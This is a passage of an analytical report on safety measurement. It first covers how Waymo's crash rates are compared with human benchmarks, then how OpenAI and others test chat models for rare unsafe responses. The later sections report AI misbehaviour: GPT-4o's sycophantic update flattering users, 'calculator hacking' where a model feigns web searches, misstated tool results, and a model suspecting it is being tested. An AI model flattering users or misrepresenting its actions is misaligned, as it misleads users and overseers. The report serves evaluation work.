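| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

In San Francisco, the human rate for all police-reported crashes rose from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. Fatal crashes were too rare for a clear result, and their ratio for San Francisco has a 90% confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.34.

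The alignment does not always help the fleet. Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 San Francisco miles in the Sunset, where people crash less often than in other parts of the city, so the city's ratio began below 1. It rose above 1 as the service expanded towards the busier northeast. In Arizona, the ratio was 1.01 for the first vehicles, which drove only in the suburb of Chandler, and 1.14 for later ones that also drove downtown. The weights therefore have to be recalculated as the service area changes.

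Time of day also affects the comparison. In San Francisco, the fleet drove 40.5% of its miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for people, and the police-reported crash rate in those hours was about 25% above average. Adjusting for time of day alone raised the human rate by 7% for police-reported crashes and 16% for crashes with an airbag deployment. These figures use human traffic data from 2016, and the study could not adjust for place and time together. Multiplying the separate adjustments for place (1.38) and time (1.07) would be right only if the daily pattern of risk were the same in every neighbourhood.

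Waymo opened a public data page in September 2024 with ordinary benchmarks and switched to aligned ones on 24 October. It also published the mileage in each cell so that others could repeat the calculation (Waymo release notes, 2025). In 2025, Waymo's researchers used the same method in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles. Compared with the aligned benchmark, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

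The next table shows roughly how much the alignment affects the injury-crash figures. Removing the alignment multiplies the fleet's rate relative to the human rate by that city's ratio. The last column uses the 2024 ratios, although Waymo's service areas have changed since then.

| | Waymo, per million miles | Aligned human rate | Reduction | Reduction without alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 86% |
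| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 66% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 53% |

The fleet's advantage is so large that the alignment changes its size but not its direction. If the fleet were about as safe as human drivers, a factor of 1.38 could change which of the two appears safer.

The overall human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles is also a weighted average. It combines five city benchmarks, weighted by Waymo's miles in each city. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the crashes expected of human drivers. If Waymo expanded faster in Phoenix than elsewhere, the overall benchmark would fall, even if nobody drove any differently.

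### What the mileage leaves open

A cell of 1.27 square kilometres can contain a busy main road and quiet side streets. If taxis keep to the main road, the cell's average human rate may be too low for a fair comparison. Smaller cells would separate the main road from the side streets, but police records do not always give a crash's exact location, and the traffic data lack detail for many local roads. A small cell may also have so few human crashes that its rate is mostly noise. Chen and colleagues excluded cells with no human traffic data; these cells contained about 0.01% of the fleet's miles. They did not adjust for weather or the day of the week, and Waymo's current figures still do not adjust for time of day.

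Unreported crashes can matter as much as location. US regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo divides human drivers' injury-crash rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the overall reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit every city. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those human benchmarks are probably too low.

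Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles can bias the comparison against the fleet. A collision between two human drivers counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo gives national figures for 2022 of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the second figure. Compared with the first, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would seem to crash about 70% more often.

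Past miles cannot provide weights for driving that has not happened yet. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven too few freeway miles so far, and reweighting the surface-street results cannot supply the missing freeway results. A new city has the same problem at first. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes a Waymo statement that human drivers in Atlanta would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the fleet's miles, while the fleet had none. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time. That chance falls to 5% only when the expected number reaches three.

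### Independent checks and objections

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

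These results support Waymo's main claim, but they depend on human reviewers' judgement about which crashes to count. If stricter reviewers had counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes, the reduction would have been 36%. If they had counted about three times as many, there would have been no reduction.

Streetsblog SF (2026) suggests that the low figure for San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as a police-reportable crash. Waymo warns in its release notes that Californian police records leave out many crashes that only damage property, which makes human drivers look safer. But Los Angeles is also in California, so this would explain the difference only if reporting were worse in San Francisco. The choice of weights could be another cause. IIHS matched the two groups by city and period but mentions no adjustment for neighbourhood in its account. If it made none, applying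 the 2024 ratio of 1.38 would raise the reduction in San Francisco from 35% to 53%.

The IIHS researchers acknowledge two further limitations (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The study includes no freeway driving, although freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Robotaxis also often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Since crashes with airbag deployments have fallen about as much as injury crashes, empty seats probably explain only a small part of the difference.

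Another objection is that the average for human drivers includes old cars without modern safety technology, as ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* points out. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25.3 million miles also compared Waymo with newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's reduction in injury claims was 90% against newer cars and 92% against all cars. For property damage, the reductions were 86% and 88%. Car age therefore seems to explain little of the gap, although Waymo was a partner in that study.

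A benchmark based on human ride-hail drivers may match the fleet's driving more closely, because they do the same job on similar streets, but its crash rates can be unreliable. Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, used 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving in San Francisco to estimate a human rate of one crash per 15,414 miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) argues that the assumptions used to combine two sets of data would make ride-hail drivers' crash rate look higher than it is. Waymo says that no public data would let others check a ride-hail benchmark across a wide range of crash types.

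Outsiders cannot do this weighting for other companies, because companies don't have to report mileage. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox but could not calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, such as collisions at intersections, with the mix for human drivers, which doesn't require mileage. This method covers every company that files crash reports, but it cannot show which one crashes least, because a company with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

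### Tests before release

Before release, a car has no driverless miles to count, so developers test it in chosen scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes tests in which Waymo's software has to respond to a danger that another road user creates. Waymo compares its collisions with those of a model of an unimpaired human driver whose eyes are on the danger. This can show that the software avoids more collisions than the model. To estimate a crash rate, testers also need each scenario's exposure, which is how often it occurs in real driving. If p(x) is the number of times scenario x occurs per mile and r(x) is the probability of a crash when it does, the crash rate per mile is

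Σ p(x) r(x).

Testers can avoid calculating this sum by simulating ordinary traffic and counting crashes. *TeraSim* (2025) did this for the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, giving it perfect information about its surroundings. In about 6,000 runs, the software crashed once every 240 miles on average, about 2,000 times as often as the paper's figure for human drivers. Simulating ordinary traffic was practical because the software crashed so often. A system as safe as those human drivers would crash once in about 540,000 miles, and most of the simulated driving would be uneventful.

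### Testing dangerous scenarios more often

Importance sampling gets more information from each test. Testers run dangerous scenarios much more often than they occur on the road, then multiply each result by the scenario's frequency on the road divided by its frequency in the tests. In the invented example below, a prototype car goes through 1,000 tests in which another car cuts in front of it.

| Gap left by the other car | Share of real cut-ins | Tests | Ratio of real to test frequency | Crashes | Crashes × ratio |
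|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 99% | 200 | 4.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 0.9% | 400 | 0.0225 | 8 | 0.18 |
| Very small | 0.1% | 400 | 0.0025 | 120 | 0.30 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | | 128 | 0.48 |

The raw result, 128 crashes in 1,000 tests, is far too high. After weighting, the estimate is 0.48 crashes per 1,000 cut-ins, or 4.8 per 10,000. If a car cuts in once every ten miles, that is 48 crashes per million miles. If testers instead drew 1,000 cut-ins in their real proportions, they would see no crashes about 62% of the time, and the standard error would be 6.9 per 10,000. Importance sampling reduces the standard error to 0.7 per 10,000, which would take about 100 times as many ordinary tests.

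Aligning human crash rates uses the same ratio. Chen and colleagues show that their formula is equivalent to multiplying each human crash by the fleet's share of miles in its cell divided by the human share. In the two-district example, each downtown crash counts 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times and each residential crash 0.43 times. A cell with many fleet miles but few human ones would have a large ratio, so a few crashes there could change the overall benchmark.

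Large ratios can also make scenario tests unstable. Suppose the prototype has a fault that makes it crash in one of every 10,000 wide-gap cut-ins, so its true crash rate is 5.8 per 10,000. In 98% of test programmes, none of the 200 wide-gap tests would reveal the fault, and the estimate would usually stay near 4.8. In the other 2%, a single wide-gap crash would add 49.5 and raise the estimate to about 54. Almost every estimate would therefore be wrong, even though the average over many programmes would be correct. The true standard error would be 7.0, about as large as with ordinary testing, but testers who saw no wide-gap crash would still calculate it as 0.7.

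Testers can limit the error by choosing half of the tests in their real proportions, so that no ratio exceeds 2. In the example, this cuts the standard error from 7.0 to 4.2. But 1,000 tests are too few to measure such a rare fault. Even if all of them tested wide gaps, the standard error would be about 3.

The estimate also depends on accurate exposures. If very small gaps make up 0.2% of real cut-ins instead of 0.1%, the original estimate rises from 4.8 to 7.8 per 10,000. Rare situations are the hardest to count in traffic data. The car itself may also affect how often they occur, because leaving more room in front may tempt more drivers to cut in.

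### Estimating a crash rate from ten tests

Regulators and outside testers may be able to afford only a few tests on real roads. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning*, propose a method for 5, 10 or 20 tests. It chooses a fixed set of scenarios and weights each by the exposure of the situations that resemble it:

w_i = Σ S(x_i, x) p(x).

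The sum runs over all real situations x, and p(x) is now the share of those situations that x makes up. S(x_i, x) is the similarity of x to test scenario x_i. For each situation, the similarities to all the chosen tests add up to 1, so its share p(x) is split among those tests.

Suppose testers of the prototype could run only wide and very small gaps, and knew from repeated runs that the crash probabilities were 0 and 30%, respectively. If they treat small gaps as 90% similar to wide ones and 10% similar to very small ones, the test with a very small gap gets a weight of 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.009 = 0.0019. The estimated crash rate is then 5.7 per 10,000, fairly close to the original 4.8. If they treat small gaps as equally similar to both, the estimate rises to 16.5 per 10,000.

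Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network to learn the similarities from four simulated driver models. They train it to minimize the largest error across these models, as in the search for small racing tests. A program then adjusts the test scenarios to reduce that error further. Most of the chosen tests are near the boundary between crashing and not crashing, where the driver models differ most.

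The researchers tested the method on three other simulated cars in cut-ins that varied only in distance and relative speed. The table shows the average error with ten tests, as a percentage of each car's true crash rate.

| How the ten tests were chosen | Car 1 (2.97 crashes per 1,000) | Car 2 (1.42) | Car 3 (0.66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn in their real proportions | 194% | 197% | 199% |
| Spread evenly over all situations | 97% | 100% | 116% |
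| The researchers' earlier method, with similarity set by hand | 36% | 40% | 75% |
| Learned similarity | 20% | 27% | 31% |

Tests in real proportions almost always produce no crashes and an estimate of zero, but occasionally they produce one and the estimate is far too high. Learned similarity is much more accurate, and its errors are usually small enough to rank these three cars, each of which crashes about twice as often as the next. But in 1% of repeated trials, the error exceeded 36% for car 1 and 59% for car 2, enough for their estimates to overlap. The comparison did not include importance sampling.

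As with the small racing tests, the guaranteed maximum error applies only to mixtures of the models used, which here are the four driver models. With one set of ten tests, this maximum was 0.15 crashes per 1,000 cut-ins, and the errors for all 1,000 mixtures the researchers tried stayed within it. The three cars in the table were not mixtures of the four models, and their average errors were larger, from 0.20 to 0.61 per 1,000. All of them followed the same simple formula for keeping their distance from the car ahead, with different settings, so a real self-driving system could differ much more from the four models.

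## Safety tests of chat models: hard cases, real traffic and rare failures

OpenAI fills its safety tests of chat models with hard cases, such as conversations where a user wants help with a crime, much as testers of self-driving cars favour dangerous scenarios. But it publishes the results without correcting for how rare such cases are in real use, so the scores measure safety in hard cases, not in ordinary use.

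### Why the tests use hard conversations

Unsafe responses are so rare in ordinary traffic that a small test can't tell two models apart. Suppose one model responds unsafely in 20 of every 100,000 conversations and another in 10. Testers would need about 120,000 ordinary conversations per model to make that difference twice its standard error. If they pick conversations on which the models fail 10% and 5% of the time, they need only about 220 per model.

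Even a test of hard cases becomes less informative as models improve. In July 2025, OpenAI wrote in its system card for ChatGPT agent (a published account of the model's tests and safeguards) that its recent models passed its standard safety test almost perfectly. The test no longer showed small improvements, so OpenAI introduced a harder set called Production Benchmarks.

OpenAI's description of this set has become more careful. In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI called the conversations "representative of production data", although it added that it had designed the set to be more challenging. In the GPT-5.4 card of 2026, it called them representative of challenging examples, said it had built the set around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and warned that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

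OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for two models released on 6 August, repeats the warning. The table gives the percentage of responses that OpenAI's grading models did not judge unsafe. The card gives no overall average, so the last row adds an unweighted one.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 95.9 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
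| Non-violent crime | 98.4 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Extremism | 94.3 | 94.3 | 90.6 | 92.5 |
| Hate | 100.0 | 96.5 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| Self-harm | 87.5 | 93.7 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| Gore | 79.7 | 82.7 | 76.5 | 86.5 |
| Sexual content | 98.9 | 97.0 | 91.4 | 97.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 99.1 | 93.9 | 92.2 | 96.6 |
| Plain average | 94.2 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 94.7 |

OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) that its new flagship did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety tests.

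### What a score on hard cases can show

These scores compare models on the same difficult conversations. OpenAI found that Sol was significantly worse than the June model on gore and sexual content, and that the other differences could be due to chance. For extremism, every published score is a multiple of 1/53, which suggests that the test set has 53 conversations. Sol's drop from 94.3% to 90.6% would then mean only two more failures.

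The comparison can still favour new models over old ones. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 1% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If testers build a set entirely from the old model's failures, the old model fails on every prompt and the new one on about 1%, although the two are equally safe. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its older models' low scores on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI had instructed the programs that wrote those prompts to defeat earlier models.

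The scores do not measure how often users encounter failures, because the tests use hard prompts and OpenAI runs them without the filters and other safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. The 2026 paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by OpenAI researchers, directly compares results on the hard prompts with the rates the researchers later measured in ChatGPT.

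| Category and models compared | Unsafe responses to hard prompts | Unsafe responses in production, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0% → 0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |

In the second and third rows, the failure rate on the hard prompts moved in the opposite direction from the production rate. The researchers made 27 comparisons of this kind. In the 13 where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the hard prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change seven times. Three of the six misses were ties, because none of the models failed any extremism prompt.

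No single factor converts failure rates on hard prompts into failure rates in production. GPT-5.4 responded unsafely to 16.9% of the hard prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content, but in production its failures on sexual content were eight times as common as those on violence.

OpenAI found a similar disagreement when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. In long conversations about self-harm with simulated users, 90.1% of the model's responses were safe, down from 96.7% for the June model, but trials with real users showed no increase in unsafe responses. OpenAI said it would investigate. Hard cases can still guide improvements, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that better results on tests built from real incidents had led to safer behaviour in production.

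### Forecasting rates from past conversations

To estimate how often users will meet a failure, testers need conversations in their real proportions. OpenAI researchers published a way to do this in December 2025 under the name of production evaluations, and developed it into the "deployment simulation" of the 2026 paper. It has five steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
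2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before, and add any to the list.
4. Have a grading model count each kind. Its share of the responses is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real traffic and compare.

Every sampled message counts equally, so each kind of message is weighted by how common it was in recent use. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, and fixed the forecasts after its release but before they looked at the outcomes. The table shows six of the 20 kinds, in cases per 100,000 responses.

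| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Most forecasts for the three models studied were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something, was too low by a factor of 21. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

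A forecast of no change is a tougher comparison. The simulation beat that forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds, but was no more accurate overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a forecast of no change is bound to be poor in those cases, and nobody knows before release which ones they will be. The simulation's clearest success was in predicting the direction of large changes. It was right in 12 of 13 comparisons, while the hard prompts were right in seven.

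The researchers also separated two sources of error. The conversations came from users of the previous model, so their mix, and therefore the weights, could be out of date. The simulation could also differ from the real ChatGPT, for example in how web searches and other tools respond. Slightly outdated weights mattered less here than the simulation's differences, which caused most of the largest errors. Without those differences, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

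Privacy rules leave some traffic out. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, after removing identifying information. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests from software that calls the models directly. All of these have zero weight, and failures may be more common in some of them.

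Outsiders have no access to ChatGPT's traffic, so the researchers tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often.

By September 2026, OpenAI was also using the method on its own employees' work with Codex, its coding agent. A language model simulates the tools, so an unreleased agent can't damage real systems. In 50,319 simulated tasks, monitors flagged GPT-6 Sol 42 times for misbehaviour of severity 3 or higher, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags are independent, that difference is about 2.3 standard errors.

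GPT-6 Sol's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 4.76% of the simulated tasks, against 0.75% in the original traffic. OpenAI repeated the comparison on tasks where none of the three models it examined had shown such signs, and the reduction in flags was about the same. Neither model had a flag of severity 4 in 50,319 tasks, but that is still compatible with a rate of up to 6 per 100,000.

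### How an average hides severe failures

For the most serious failures, even 6 per 100,000 could be far too many. The following invented example compares two chat models.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a minor failure | 2.00% | 1.97% |
| Conversations with a severe failure | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Score (share with no failure) | 0.9800 | 0.9803 |
| Expected severe failures in a billion conversations | 100 | 1,000 |

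F scores 0.0003 higher but has ten times as many severe failures. A billion conversations is a realistic volume. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a 2025 post, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so two conversations each would make a billion in a week.

Weighting failures by importance could correct the ranking. Over a billion conversations, E has 300,000 more minor failures than F, and F has 900 more severe ones. E is therefore the better choice if one severe failure is worse than about 333 minor ones. But testers would struggle to measure the severe-failure rates used in this calculation. In a simulation of one million conversations, E would have no severe failures 90% of the time, and F would have none 37% of the time. Testers would need more than five million conversations per model for the difference in severe-failure rates to be twice its standard error.

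*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests using importance sampling here, as car testers do. This method would not help with failures that only a new ability makes possible, because old conversations may never involve that ability.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimate each test query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a response to it contains the harmful behaviour. A single response shows only whether the model misbehaved that time, but testers can estimate p by sending the same query many times. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 counts as safe in an ordinary test, even though its p is 0.001.

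The researchers then look at how the highest values of p grow as the number of queries, n, increases. They convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the value of p that only one query in n should exceed, which serves as the forecast for the worst of n queries. When the line fits, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor.

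For example, suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier size. The forecast assumes that it will shrink by the same ratio each time queries become ten times rarer.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast p for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
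| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would almost certainly find no failures, but the forecast is that an attacker with 100,000 queries might find a query that works after about 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling many responses. They based their forecasts on 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000 others.

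Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Most of these misses must involve very small probabilities, since the average error in p itself was below 0.02. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the top ten, gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

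In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to 10,000 queries and checked the responses for a key ingredient or a similar term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

A dangerous query isn't necessary for a dangerous total. The chance of at least one harmful response to n queries, with one response each, is

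1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each of a million queries independently has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a harmful response, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed.

All these forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same population as the real ones. A forecast based on machine-written attacks estimates the risk if people send 90,000 similar attacks. It doesn't predict how many attacks people will send or whether they will adapt to the model's refusals. The experiments also covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test, while forecasting for a billion queries from a test of 1,000 means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

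### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Both kinds of forecast start with a behaviour that somebody has chosen to count or that an automated audit has found. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a launch whose tests did not cover sycophancy. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

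OpenAI blames a combination of changes that had each looked useful. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training combines several rewards with different weights, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard test results looked good before the launch, and a small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided that the good results outweighed their doubts. No launch test measured sycophancy, so it had zero weight, and the model could become far more sycophantic without lowering any score.

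By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the update was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Real users supplied the conversations in the A/B test, so their mix was probably close to that of normal use. But the users' ratings, like the votes on LMArena, measured which responses people liked, and people often like agreement. A simulated deployment would also have contained plenty of conversations in which the model could flatter someone, but a grader or auditor would have had to recognise flattery as a fault. The only evidence that an automated audit can do this is one case, calculator hacking, which the researchers found retrospectively.

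OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, give hands-on testing more influence, and publish known limitations with each update.

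### Separate limits, worst cases and lists of failures

The two versions of GPT-5.5 Instant in the first table show why one average is a poor basis for such decisions. Their averages differ by 0.04 points, so a reader who saw only those would have no reason to look further. But between May and June, the share of unsafe responses fell from 12.5% to 6.3% for self-harm and rose from 0.9% to 6.1% for sexual content involving minors. Chance may explain some of this if the test sets are small.

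With a separate limit for each category, an improvement on self-harm can't offset a decline elsewhere. OpenAI already publishes comparisons by category, and a developer can address a decline in one category without rejecting the whole model. When Sol did worse on sexual content, OpenAI added a safeguard to keep graphic material from reaching users.

However, setting more limits raises the chance of a false alarm. If 20 independent categories each have a 5% chance of failing through noise alone, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail. Someone also has to choose the limits, and a limit of 95% on hard prompts has no fixed meaning for users. A limit of 10 cases per 100,000 responses is easier to understand, but it has to allow for forecast errors. Calculator hacking was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000, well within that limit, but occurred at a rate of 35 per 100,000.

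Judging each model by its worst category requires no limits, but it gives all the weight to one category, which is gore for all four models in the table. The worst score rose from 79.7% in May to 82.7% in June, so the June version would have counted as an improvement under this rule, and the change in sexual content involving minors would not have counted at all. Gore may also score lowest only because OpenAI chose harder prompts for it.

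A worst-case rule makes more sense for repeated attacks of the same kind, where one success may be all the attacker needs. In one jailbreak test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists all n attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with an average score of 99% resists 100 in a row 37% of the time, and one with an average score of 99.9% does so 90% of the time.

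Developers can also publish the average with a list of the serious failures. Reviewers could read all 42 of GPT-6 Sol's higher-severity flags in a day or two, and might notice a pattern that no category covers. But OpenAI had something like this in April 2025, when it had both good averages and doubts from its testers, and it went with the averages. A list offers more protection if the developer decides beforehand which kinds of failure will stop a release.
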